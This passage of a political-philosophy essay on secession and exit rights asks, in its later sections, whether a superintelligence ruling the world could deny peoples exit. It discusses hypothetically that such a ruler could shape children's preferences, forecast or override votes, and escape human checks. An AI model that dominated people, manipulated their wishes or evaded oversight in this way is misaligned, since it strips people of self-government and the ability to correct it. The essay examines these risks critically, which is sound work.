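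In the third case, the region may leave only if the centre treats it very badly. Terms worth 10 would be bad enough to allow this, so the centre has to offer at least 20, and bargaining brings the region to 35. This limited right is therefore enough to make membership better than independence, even if the region never uses it. The result depends on the centre believing that terms worth 10 would allow the region to leave, which is doubtful when no court is responsible for deciding such cases.

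The example assumes that both sides know all the figures, bargain equally well, and would carry out their threats if talks failed. It also assumes that each side acts as a single person and that they can divide the 100 however they like. A region that is bluffing, or whose voters would reject independence, would get less than 45 once the centre realised this.

The figures are invented, so they cannot show how much any real region would gain from a right to leave. They also do not show that the right makes a country richer, because the total is 100 in every case and losses from failed talks or war are left out. A larger share is not necessarily fairer. In the last case the region gets 60 because its departure would hurt the centre so much, perhaps because the region contains the only port. That also gives the centre more reason to stop the region by force.

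### How an exit right can work without anyone leaving

Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, ask whether two independent states would form a federation in the first place. Their model has these steps:

1. Each state can produce something alone, and together they produce more.
2. In each period one state holds the majority and proposes how to divide the joint product. A politically dominant state holds the majority more often.
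3. The other state can accept the offer, or refuse it and cause a deadlock. In a deadlock each state has what it can produce alone, minus a cost.
4. If the constitution allows secession, the state in the minority can also leave for good, at a one-off cost.

If the minority has no right to secede, the majority offers it only what the minority would have in a deadlock, which is less than the minority could produce alone. A weaker state therefore gains from the union only in the periods when it holds the majority. If it expects few such periods, it will refuse to join, even though a fair division would leave both states better off. The stronger state can promise to be generous, but nothing would make it keep the promise once the weaker state had joined.

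Being able to leave can make a weaker state willing to join a union in which its partner holds the majority more of the time. In the bargaining example, the states would produce 30 and 40 alone and 100 together, and a deadlock costs each of them 10. By the formulas of Leventoglu and colleagues, the weaker state would join a union without exit only if its partner held the majority no more than 80 per cent of the time. If it could leave at a cost of 5, it would join as long as its partner held the majority less than about 89 per cent of the time.

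No state secedes in this model, because the dominant state offers just enough to prevent it. The right to secede has no effect when the states have similar influence, since neither would give up its turns in power. It also has no effect when a state would lose too much by leaving. The right is therefore most useful to a people that seldom wins and could leave without losing too much, although it cannot make the union worthwhile for a people that almost never wins.

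Burma's history fits the model only at first. In 1947 representatives of the hill peoples said they would join a federal Burma only with equal status, full internal autonomy and a right to secede at any time after independence. The new constitution included a right to secede, but its holders had to wait ten years to use it. In 1962, while Shan leaders were campaigning for a looser federation, General Ne Win seized power and set the constitution aside. The promised right to secede had helped persuade the hill peoples to join, but it did not protect them once the army could stop them from using it.

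This problem may help explain why Leventoglu and colleagues found explicit secession clauses in only four national constitutions, those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. If weak states doubt that they could really leave, the federations that most need an exit clause may never form. By contrast, they cite a sample of 142 treaties, 60 per cent of which had an exit clause. Forcing a sovereign state to remain in a treaty is difficult, and states usually join treaties by consent, whereas many federations began with conquest.

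### Buchanan's argument from incentives

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has made the best-known case for treating secession as a last resort. Under his remedial-right theory, a group may secede unilaterally only if it has suffered serious injustice, such as massive violations of human rights or the unjust annexation of its territory. He later added a third ground, a state's persistent breach of an agreement to let the group govern itself. According to *Secession and Political Capacity*, this kind of theory gives Catalans no right to leave Spain.

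Buchanan argues, in part, that if any region could leave after a majority vote, a central government that wanted to keep its territory would have a reason to refuse autonomy. A regional parliament could organise the vote and then run the new state. The central government might also keep the region too poor or dependent to manage alone. If a region can leave only after grave injustice, a government can grant it autonomy without risking the country's borders, and can protect those borders by treating the region well.

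The fear of losing a region may instead make a government treat it better, as in the bargaining example. Hirschman describes both reactions to emigration. In the 1950s large numbers of people were leaving Ireland and East Germany. In 1958 the Irish government adopted an economic plan meant to give people reasons to stay, while in 1961 the East German government built the Berlin Wall. Buchanan is therefore predicting that governments threatened with secession would too often try to prevent it by restricting regions rather than by giving them reasons to stay.

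He is probably right about governments that could easily suppress a region. But Britain gave Scotland a parliament in the late 1990s even though a nationalist party wanted independence, because British leaders hoped that autonomy would satisfy most Scots. The studies of autonomy and conflict described earlier suggest that this hope is often reasonable. A government that shared it might grant autonomy even if regions had a wide right to leave.

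Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, accepts that only an injustice can justify unilateral secession, but would count more things as unjust. He argues that every nation has a right to internal self-determination, whether or not anyone has wronged it, so a state that denies a nation this right gives it grounds to leave. This would give governments a reason to grant autonomy, because refusing it would put their territory at risk. The rule would be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide which groups are nations and how much autonomy a state owes them, and Quebec and the rest of Canada have argued about both for decades.

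### Sunstein's case against exit clauses

In 1991, when several Eastern European countries were drafting new constitutions, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that constitutions should not include a right to secede, though he accepted that secession can be morally justified. In a passage that Leventoglu and colleagues quote, he warned that such a right would increase ethnic and factional conflict, make compromise less likely and invite blackmail.

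Sunstein also saw a constitution as a long-term commitment, which works only if its members expect it to last. If a region with most of a country's oil could leave at will, its leaders could threaten to leave whenever parliament debated taxes. Other regions would also hesitate to help pay for a pipeline that might soon belong to a foreign country. The region that gets 60 in the bargaining example is doing roughly what Sunstein feared by taking a larger share because of the damage it could cause.

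There is some evidence that voters use secession in this way, to demand other things. CSIS's *Alberta Separatism Would Harm Both Canada and the United States* cites polling in which about 28 per cent of Albertans had separatist views. A fifth of that group mainly wanted to express frustration, and another quarter supported separation only conditionally. The October ballot had nine other questions, mostly on immigration and constitutional change. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026), the provincial government campaigned for a Yes to all nine. Three quarters of voters rejected separation, which made it a weak threat, so the result must have disappointed anyone who hoped the question would put pressure on Ottawa.

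Leventoglu and colleagues reply that Sunstein overlooks unions that would never form without an exit clause. They agree with him that federalism, entrenched rights and judicial review can also protect a weaker region and can make a right to secede unnecessary. But constitutional guarantees cover only interests that the drafters foresaw, and they often depend on courts that a government may ignore. Rules that give small regions equal power let a minority block what most people want, whereas a region that secedes no longer shares a government with everyone else. However, a region loses so much by seceding that the threat prevents only serious abuses, and an individual whom the government mistreats can go to court but cannot secede.

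Leaving secession out of a constitution has its own dangers. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019) found that ambiguous constitutions let secessionist movements gain support, and that ambiguity is associated with more violence but not with a better chance of success. They recommend that drafters address the question openly. Chen and Ordeshook (1994) offer a possible explanation. Their game with three regions has two stable outcomes. Either a disadvantaged region leaves and the others let it go, or it stays because the others would punish it for leaving. A clear constitution can establish which outcome everyone should expect, but under an ambiguous one, a region may expect tolerance while the government prepares to punish it. Sunstein could accept this argument against silence and still recommend an explicit ban.

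### Consent, capacity and the comparison of governments

Other philosophers think that a group may leave even if nobody has treated it unjustly. In *Choice Theories of Secession*, Speetzen and Wellman use the term "choice theory" for the view that some groups may secede at their own discretion. Nationalist theories also don't require that a group has suffered injustice, but they give the right to secede only to culturally distinct groups with a territory.

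Harry Beran's argument for a right to secede, developed in the 1980s, starts from consent. If a government's authority over adults depends on their agreement, they need a realistic way to withhold it. Emigration is a poor way to do so, because people who move abroad can lose their jobs, families and language. Beran would therefore let a group concentrated in one territory secede if most of its members want to. He allowed exceptions, for example when the group is too small to run a state or intends to oppress a minority of its own.

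*Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* explains Buchanan's main objection, which is that secessionists, unlike emigrants, claim part of the state's territory. Withdrawing consent might free people from a government without entitling them to the land they live on. Beran's supporters can reply that, on a consent theory, the state's authority over that land also came from its inhabitants. This reply seems right about political authority, but the other citizens still have a fair claim to compensation for the roads, ports and military bases they helped pay for.

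Another objection concerns people in the territory who voted to stay. Beran's answer was to repeat the procedure, so that a district of the departing region could vote to remain in the old state. *How to Partition Alberta* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, took up this problem before the province voted. Repeated votes can help a town near the border, but not neighbours on the same street who disagree. Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make forced population transfers almost inevitable in practice, although no major theorist supports such transfers. He thinks even remedial theories need an answer to this. The problem is worse for Beran because his rule would allow many more secessions.

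In *A Theory of Secession* (2005), Wellman argues that states are valuable because they perform functions that nothing else can perform as well, such as securing a just peace. He therefore considers moving a border permissible if it does not interrupt these functions. Morris reports in his review of the book that, on this view, any group may leave if both it and the remaining state could still perform the necessary functions.

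This needs a further step, because a change can be harmless without anyone having a right to it. Wellman supplies it with an argument about annexation. If a large country took over a well-governed neighbour without exploiting anyone or making anyone poorer, most people would still think that it had wronged the neighbour. Wellman concludes that a capable group has a claim to govern itself that does not depend on the benefits, and that a capable region inside a state has the same claim.

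Weltman (2018) doubts that political self-determination is important enough to support this conclusion. He would permit a secession only if it is better from a cosmopolitan point of view, which gives everyone's interests equal weight wherever they live. Wellman's supporters could answer that Weltman then has to approve of some annexations that seem plainly wrong. This answer is partly convincing, but the annexed country in such a case already has institutions that its people built and control. A region with its own parliament has something similar to lose, so its case is stronger than that of a region with no government of its own.

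Buchanan's worry about incentives also applies to Wellman's theory, because a government could keep a region from qualifying to secede by never letting it learn to govern itself. Wellman's supporters can say that he describes what groups are morally entitled to, and that international law might still need a narrower rule. But then the two theories would differ much less in practice.

The law professor Ilya Somin considers a secession defensible if most people in the region support it, if the new government would respect basic rights or at least violate them less than the old one, and if it would be no worse overall. He sets out this view in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Potential Upcoming Canadian Secession Referenda and the Broader Issues they Raise*, written before the votes of October 2026.

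Somin thinks Quebec clearly fails. In his view, the federal government does not oppress French speakers, while Quebec's own laws already restrict the use of English and the religious freedom of many public employees. Independence would remove the remaining constitutional limits on such laws. Alberta might pass, because its separatists mainly want different economic policies, and he sees some merit in their complaints about federal taxes and blocked pipelines.

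Somin still doubts that independence would help Alberta, which has no coast and would need Canada or the United States to let its oil through. The provincial government, which opposes independence, estimated transition costs of 400 billion Canadian dollars, about five times its annual budget, and further costs of 25 to 50 billion a year. Somin thinks even a third of that would be a large cost.

The obvious objection is that such a comparison depends on the politics of whoever makes it. Somin admits that by "freer" he means freer in the libertarian sense, and that people on the left might see the same changes as a loss. A Quebec nationalist would defend the language laws as protection for French on a mostly English-speaking continent. Somin has a better answer on basic rights than on economic policy, because a group that wants to escape domination by a majority has little ground to dominate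 its own minorities. Neither province has met his requirement of majority support. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Is this the season of secession?* that Albertans voted heavily to stay and that the Parti Québécois returned to power with only 28 per cent of the vote.

### Peoples that always lose the vote

Suppose a people holds 20 of the 100 seats in a parliament. If the other 80 members always vote together, those 20 seats never change a result. If the others usually split 45 to 35, the same 20 seats decide every close vote. A people's influence therefore depends on how much the other members disagree, which it cannot control. Quebecers have often had such influence because national parties compete for their votes.

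Catholics in Northern Ireland had representation in the region's parliament but little influence on its legislation. The parliament sat from 1921 to 1972, and the Unionist Party, supported mainly by Protestants, won every election. Nationalist members, elected mainly by Catholics, boycotted the parliament for part of that time and got only one bill of their own passed, a 1931 measure to protect wild birds.

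A people that is always outvoted on certain matters is governed by others on those matters, even though its members have a share in governing the state. A defender of majority rule could say that such a people still governs itself, since its members have equal votes and nobody is entitled to win. This is a good answer to a party that lost the last election and may win the next, but it is much less convincing for a people that has no realistic prospect of winning later or on some other subject.

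How much being outvoted matters to a minority depends on the subject of the vote. A minority that loses every vote on income tax at least pays the same tax as the majority, but when it loses every vote on the language of its own schools, the majority is making decisions that hardly affect anyone outside the minority. The Canadian judges' test would not distinguish these cases, because it was based mainly on who held office.

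A veto prevents the majority from imposing terms, but its value depends on which side suffers more from a deadlock. Suppose that in the bargaining example the region cannot leave but can block any agreement, and that a deadlock would leave it with 25 and the centre with 35. The region then gets 45, the same as if it were free to leave. If a deadlock would leave it with 10 and the centre with 60, it gets only 25, and the veto has gained it nothing. A people that needs new schools or roads can be in this position, because it cannot use a veto to get them built.

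Vetoes can also stop a government from working. Under Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, the assembly's most important decisions need support from both unionist and nationalist members, and the two sides must share the executive. The leading party on either side can bring the executive down by withdrawing from it. Sinn Féin did so in 2017, leaving the region without a full government for three years, and the Democratic Unionist Party did so in 2022, leaving it without one for two years.

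Autonomy is more useful where a people's affairs can be separated from everyone else's. Ålanders, for example, don't need to win votes in Finland's parliament to run their own schools. But autonomy gives a people no influence over decisions the whole country has to take together, such as going to war, so the people still needs representation or a veto for those.

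## Whether the case for denying exit holds for a superintelligence ruling the world

A people under a single world government would never have to vote on going to war with another state, because no other state would exist. This is much of the attraction of letting one superintelligence rule the world. In the strongest version of the proposal the ruler is competent and benevolent, and it offers every people the same terms:

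- The ruler keeps the peace and stops anyone from building weapons of mass destruction.
- Each people makes its own laws on matters such as schools, language and land.
- Each people has representatives who take part in decisions that affect everyone.
- No people may leave, however its members vote.

Many people would gain from these terms. A woman whose government bans her language and jails her party's leaders would get more than international law has ever secured for her. She would have no right to secede, but she probably doesn't have one now.

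People have long hoped that a ruler of everything would rule fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the Italian poet Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that a universal monarch would own everything, so he would want nothing more, and that he would keep kings content within their own borders. No human emperor has fit this description, but a superintelligence might.

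In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify. A singleton can allow a great deal of autonomy, since the ruler could be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background rules while the inhabitants pursued very different aims. Exit is harder to accommodate, because by Bostrom's definition a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

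A benevolent ruler also needs a way to work out what is good for the people it rules. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligence should act on what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree.

Neither writer discusses whether a people could secede. Yudkowsky mentions a territorial dispute only to say that the initial program would not settle whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine. Writers on superintelligence rarely consider peoples, and no court has considered a superintelligent ruler, so the legal comparisons below are inferences from today's law. Some people reject the premise. Tony Rost reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for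 international action to prevent the uncontrolled development of superintelligence.

### Whether the peoples agreed to join

The law on secession assumes an existing state. A superintelligence's world order would be new, and nearly every people in it would recently have belonged to another state. If the ruler had taken control without asking them, it would be more like a conqueror than like Canada. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and many Western governments never accepted the annexation. When the three countries broke away in 1991, those governments treated them as states that had recovered their independence, so they did not need a right to secede.

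A world ruler could not easily use territorial integrity to justify holding on to a people either. The International Court of Justice confined that principle to relations between states, and there would be no such relations in a world with only one authority.

In the 1790s, the philosopher Immanuel Kant considered how states could leave a lawless condition in which any of them might attack another. Many readers think he rejected a world state. Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that Kant regarded a federation of states with coercive powers as the ideal, but thought that no one may force a state to join.

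Kant thought that individuals without a government may force one another to form one, because even a bad state gives them laws they lacked. But peoples organised as states already have laws, and a powerful federation could replace their institutions with worse ones. Kleingeld explains that even a well-meaning federation would override the people's right to decide for themselves. People ruled by a dictator may want him gone without wanting the constitution their rescuers have in mind.

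This seems right, and it applies directly to a benevolent superintelligence. But Kant used "people" to mean individuals united under common laws, not a group with a shared culture or ancestry, so his argument protects Canada more clearly than it protects Quebec or the Crees.

Kant recommended a voluntary league for as long as states were unwilling to form a federation. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he described a congress of states that could be dissolved at any time, and contrasted it with the American union, which rested on a constitution and could not be dissolved. In *Perpetual Peace*, he wanted peace to come from a balance of powers and their lively competition, because a despot secures peace by weakening everyone else.

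Kant objected to a universal monarchy because laws lose their force as a government's range increases, and because a "soulless despotism" would lead to "the graveyard of freedom". The first objection assumes human officials. A superintelligence could administer a village in the Andes as closely as a capital city, so this objection largely disappears. The fear of despotism becomes more serious, because Kant expected such a despotism to collapse into anarchy eventually, while Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever.

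If every people had joined after a free and informed vote, the ruler would have a much better claim. Under the UN's 1960 rules on colonies, a colony can integrate with another state on the basis of such a vote, and the rules do not include a right to reconsider. But a vote by Canadians as a whole to join the world order would not show that the Crees had agreed. The ruler would have to ask each people separately and let those that refused stay out.

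### Which reasons for refusing exit survive

Suppose the peoples did join freely, and one later wants to leave. Of the usual reasons for refusing, only the danger to minorities keeps most of its force.

Governments mainly fear that secession will lead to war. A breakaway province may draw in a neighbouring state, as East Pakistan drew in India, or encourage other provinces to follow. If a superintelligence ruled the world, no neighbour would have an army, and the ruler could stop fighting before it spread. The danger would return if so many communities left that they became rivals, or if one of them grew strong enough to challenge the ruler. That risk gives the ruler a reason to limit how many communities leave or how powerful they become, but little reason to stop a community of thirty thousand islanders from leaving.

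Stability is an even weaker reason to stop peoples from separating from one another within the world order. If Quebec left Canada but remained under the world ruler, its new border would matter about as much as the border of a Swiss canton. Jura separated from the canton of Bern in 1979 but stayed in Switzerland, and nobody's security suffered. The proposal prohibits leaving the world order, but it could still allow peoples to leave one another quite freely.

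Minorities are a harder problem, because some people in any departing territory want to stay, and a superintelligence cannot change the fact that neighbours disagree. Such minorities might be worse off than they are today, since the only outside authority that could protect them would be the ruler their community had just left. The ruler could promise to take back anyone who asked and to provide a home and an income, which few states could afford to do. That would help adults who knew what life outside offered, but it would do less for a child whom the community had taught to fear it.

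Yudkowsky met a similar difficulty when he considered a superintelligence that granted each person their own improved wishes. He thought an infant's improved wishes might not include growing up into an ordinary human being, and that most people would want someone to intervene. He was unsure whether they would be right.

Protecting minorities is a good reason to attach conditions to exit, such as respect for basic rights and the option to return, and to refuse exit to a community that plans to persecute someone. But it would justify refusing a community that meets the conditions only if nobody could check whether it kept meeting them, and a superintelligence could check this better than anyone.

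Shared debts have never been a strong reason to refuse exit altogether. When Czechoslovakia split, the Czech and Slovak governments divided most of the federal property two to one, roughly in line with population. A very productive world order could write off a departing people's share of the debt. Some shared commitments would still matter, because a community that left could benefit from other communities' limits on pollution without observing them itself. The ruler could require it to keep to the limits or pay for the damage.

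Sunstein fears that a region could blackmail the centre by threatening to leave, which works only if the centre has something to lose, such as its only port. A superintelligence could build another port in a week, so the threat would show only that the people preferred to go.

A group could still threaten to do harm. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's idea, credits Thomas Cederborg with a warning about this. Suppose groups bargain over the future, and a lottery makes one person dictator if they fail to agree. If one per cent of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be a hundred times as bad as the best future would be good, the others might give that one per cent everything to avoid the lottery.

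The mistake is to give every group a chance of power over all the others if the groups fail to agree. A right to leave and self-govern does not give any group that chance, as long as the departing community cannot build something that would give it such power.

### Weapons built outside the order

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers whether some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governance becomes far stronger than it is today. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. If even one person in a million used this to destroy a city, civilisation could not survive. He does not claim that such a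 technology is coming, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

Bostrom then supposes that a single malicious act could cause a pandemic that killed billions. He argues that it would be unacceptable for any state to fail to monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent this, even out of respect for their privacy. He is writing about states in today's world, but the same reasoning would cover a people that had left a world order. This is the strongest reason for denying exit, because a single exception could be enough to kill billions. By contrast, he points out that the world can tolerate a few polluters and hold them to account afterwards, because dangerous emissions take time to build up.

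The argument justifies only a partial ban on leaving. Bostrom says that it supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and to solve coordination problems that could otherwise end in devastation. That power need not extend to making states cooperate on many other issues. This implies that a people could leave the ruler's parliament and courts and stop paying its taxes, as long as inspectors could still enter the people's laboratories.

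Governments made roughly this distinction when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. They pressed the new states to give up the weapons but not their independence, and by the end of 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia. In return, Russia and other states promised to respect Ukraine's borders, a promise Russia broke in 2014. A people that disarms in order to leave therefore needs protection from whoever enforces the disarmament, but under a single world ruler, only the enforcer could provide it.

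One could object that a people under permanent inspection has not really left. Many independent states already accept nuclear inspections, but they can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. Bostrom's argument would not allow a people to withdraw from inspection. The objection is strongest if the inspections are very intrusive. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, and calculates that at about 140 dollars per person a year it would cost less than one per cent of the world's output. A people that wanted to leave because it hated being watched would gain almost nothing if it still had to wear the device after leaving.

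How much the ruler may demand should therefore depend on the danger. Bostrom says that his argument's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also says that a vulnerability can close, for example when someone finds an affordable defence. Restrictions that relied on that danger would then no longer be justified. A farming community without laboratories or powerful computers would need only light checks from the start. It would be much harder to let a community leave if it meant to build its own superintelligence, because a rival superintelligence could threaten everyone else.

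Bostrom also lists drawbacks of a world government. It would be a single point of failure, and if a sufficiently bad ideology captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. It would also be even further removed from culturally cohesive "peoples" than ordinary states are.

### What a people could no longer count on

Today's law withholds a right to secede but does not make secession impossible. Bangladesh became independent although its people had no clearly established right to leave. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so no people could take control of their territory and wait for recognition. The same rule would therefore be far stricter under a singleton.

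A superintelligence ruling the world would also leave no other states. Today, other states decide whether to recognise new countries, and Bostrom describes less formal ways in which they limit the damage a bad government can do. A badly run state may fall behind its rivals, or other states may intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, and foreign ideas and technologies may gradually reach those who stay. A better society next door can inspire a revolution. None of this would work under a bad singleton. The Covenant's right to leave any country would be of very little use, because there would be no other country to go to.

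Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. That would help, but the ruler would still choose which societies to allow and could close them if one became an embarrassment.

Peoples today have no court that can decide whether their state has oppressed them badly enough to justify leaving, but they can at least appeal to governments and officials who do not answer to that state, as the Ålanders did at the League of Nations. If a superintelligence ruled the world, every judge would depend on it for authority, and probably for evidence. It might be an excellent judge of a dispute between Quebec and Canada, which is the role Dante gave his monarch, but it would be judging itself when a people complained about its own rule.

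Finally, most governments need their people's taxes and work, and in a democracy their votes, so a people with no right to leave can still go on strike or bring down a coalition. A superintelligence with enough machines would need none of these. If it let a people leave, they would gain a refuge but no leverage over how it treated those who stayed. They might also lose access to the ruler's medicine, and their children might then die of diseases that nobody else had any more, which few parents would choose. A benevolent ruler could keep supplying the medicine, but the community would have no power to make it do so.

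Exit would not end the ruler's power either. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily with someone, whether or not anyone uses it. On that definition, a people that had left with permission would still live under domination, because the ruler could reverse the exit at any time. It would govern itself from day to day, which is very valuable, but it would lack the security that most independent states have against their neighbours.

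### When the ruler can predict or shape the vote

Without exit, a people has to rely on its autonomy and its representatives. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost examines a much milder arrangement than world rule, in which a superintelligence has one limited task, such as checking treaty compliance, and human governments keep all other powers and can shut it down. Even this fails four of Rost's six tests. Better design might fix two of the failures, which concern the limits on the system's powers and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and freedom from domination, require new political theory.

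Few legislators could set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation has met its target, question the central bank's governor and appoint someone else. If the governor were a superintelligence, they might be unable to follow its reasons or tell whether it had caused a good result. It could also foresee and influence the figures they used to judge it. They could not be sure that those figures measured the right things, because checking this might take abilities they lack.

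This affects representation more than autonomy. A people's delegate might vote on a plan for the world's climate over the next three centuries without being able to judge whether the plan was good. Her vote would still count, but it would express little more than trust. Someone who cares only about results could reply that she doesn't need to understand the plan if her people prosper. Rost takes this reply seriously, but even judging by results requires someone other than the ruler to measure them.

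Ålanders, by contrast, could tell whether their children were learning Swedish without understanding a superintelligence. A people can judge its own schools, festivals and land rules fairly well, so autonomy over such matters could remain real, though its scope might shrink. Rost expects legislatures to hand over one subject after another because the system does better. Rost also expects emergencies and problems that cross boundaries to move more power upwards. A people could lose most of its self-government this way without anyone breaking a rule.

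In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that prediction cannot replace participation. Voters who learn of a forecast may change their minds because of it. Even if the forecast were perfect, people affected by a decision need open procedures in which they can contribute what they know, contest the outcome and demand reasons. On this view, a ruler that could forecast the result of a people's referendum to within a tenth of a percentage point would still have reason to hold the vote.

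Their main target is AI that developers train as though the world would not react to it, so a defender of the proposal could say that a better-designed ruler would avoid the problem. That reply answers the worry about accuracy but not the one about procedure. The UN's rules on integration, for example, require a vote open to all adults, and a colonial power could not satisfy them with a reliable estimate of how the inhabitants would have voted.

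Yudkowsky offers a better argument for looking beyond how people vote to what they want. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. Some people who vote for independence may be making the same kind of mistake, if they expect it to make them richer when it would make them poorer. A voter who wants her people to govern themselves even if they would be poorer is not making that mistake.

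Yudkowsky would give Fred the final say in a dispute among human beings if Fred had heard the argument and still disagreed. He thought that a superintelligence called for different precautions, so it might overrule a people that had considered everything and still wanted to leave. But it might not, because in his plan a strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent. Arbital adds that a small group should be able to prevent something it strongly opposes if the rest of humanity gains little from it. Most of humanity would gain very little from keeping a small people against its will, which is a good argument for letting it leave.

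Other parts of the plan are harder to apply. Preventing something requires less agreement than making it happen, and the superintelligence should not intervene where people's improved wishes differ. But not intervening could mean keeping a people in the order or leaving it out, depending on whether its departure or its membership counts as the intervention. Yudkowsky was also unsure about his rules for weighing wishes, and in the same paper he moved them from the initial design to a list of possible later features.

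Yudkowsky's plan offers a way out to humanity as a whole, but not to a single people. The system would replace itself or shut down if humanity's combined wishes were against it. He admitted that an 80 per cent majority might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he did not trust himself, or any programmer, to write one for all of humanity. When a critic asked for a minority to have power only over itself, he replied that building this in would impose one answer on everyone. That is true, but building in collective rule also imposes an answer, and a small people has more to fear from it.

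The ruler might also change what people want. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people's preferences are partly a product of the systems they use, so a system that satisfies them may only be satisfying wishes it helped create. A superintelligence that taught a people's children and selected its news could make independence seem old-fashioned within a generation, without banning any books. National governments have long used schools for similar purposes, but families, churches and foreign broadcasters competed with them, and ministers could not foresee the effect of each lesson.

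People can come to like a government without being manipulated. Ireland's economic plan of 1958 was meant to make people want to stay, and few would say it wronged them. Comparing a ruler's subjects with similar people who had lived outside its influence would help to tell good government from manipulation, but under a complete singleton there would be no such people. Even one independent community would give those who stay some evidence about how well they were being governed, so this argument for exit does not depend on the interests of those who leave.

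A people can also lose the ability to govern itself. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who grow used to AI diagnosis and become worse at reading scans without it. If a people's officials let the ruler draft their laws and budgets for forty years, their successors may be unable to run a state. On Wellman's theory, the people would then no longer qualify to secede, and its vote to remain would be weak evidence that it approved of the ruler.

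### Keeping the decision open

The philosopher William MacAskill calls a society a "viatopia" if it is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future should look like. In a 2026 essay published by the research organisation Forethought, he provisionally suggests that such a society might need, among other things, to keep a wide variety of futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn the structures that do this.

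MacAskill does not discuss secession, but secession brings the two aims into conflict. A permanent ban on leaving would protect the structure but close one of a people's main options. If every people had an unconditional right to leave, a few dangerous departures could bring down the structure that protects everyone else's options.

One solution would be to deny exit at first and allow it later. The ruler could relax a ban on leaving once it had defences against the worst weapons, but it might be unable to bring back a community that had used its freedom to build them. This is a good argument for caution in the early years. Yudkowsky argues similarly for starting with humanity's combined wishes instead of each individual's. A collective system could later decide to let individuals go their own way, he says, but individuals who had already separated could not reverse the process.

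The argument for waiting assumes that the option to leave will still exist later. A people that spends two generations under the ruler's teaching may no longer have the institutions to govern itself, or the wish to, so waiting can be irreversible too. A promise to allow exit later would also be hard to rely on. The delayed right to secede in Burma's constitution did nothing for the hill peoples once General Ne Win had seized power. A superintelligence might be far more trustworthy than he was, but if it broke its promise, the peoples waiting to leave would have no army of their own and no foreign government to turn to.

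## Arrangements between full exit and none

A world ruler could let a people leave in part, or on conditions, without releasing every people that asked. Suppose a region of two million people votes on whether to stay under a superintelligence that rules the world, and 70 per cent vote to leave. If the vote reflects the whole population, about 600,000 inhabitants would rather stay. Some 250,000 of them live in the region's port, where they are the majority. The other 350,000 share towns and streets with people who want to leave. The superintelligence has treated everyone well, and the region has no dangerous weapons.

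### Individuals may leave, but communities may not

The ruler could reply that anyone in the region is free to move. Under this arrangement, each community makes its own rules and any individual may move to another community, but no community may leave the framework that keeps the peace among them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended something close to this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He did not believe that one society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra. So his utopia is "a framework for utopias", where people form whatever communities they like and nobody can impose one on others. He added that even if a single best society existed, nobody could find it just by thinking. People would have to try out communities, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones. A superintelligence weakens this second argument because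 it might design a society better than any person could, but people would still differ in which society suits them best.

Nozick would let a small community be stricter than a nation, partly because its members cannot avoid one another and may own their land jointly. The community could ban books, or require equal sharing as a kibbutz does, without exempting members who want to stay, whereas a nation would have to allow exemptions. A region of two million is much more like a nation, so by his reasoning it could not impose a strict way of life on 600,000 dissenters merely because they were free to move.

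The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, not a hierarchy. Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) explains that society is the sea in this metaphor, associations are the islands, and people who reject an island's rules leave or face exclusion. Nozick thought a minimal state could provide his framework for utopia, but according to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas thinks such a utopia is possible only outside the state. He would presumably object even more to a ruler that no community could leave, though Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that he does not reject every role for a state.

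The blogger Scott Alexander worked out what the central authority would have to do. In Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. A central government called UniGov then takes on these tasks:

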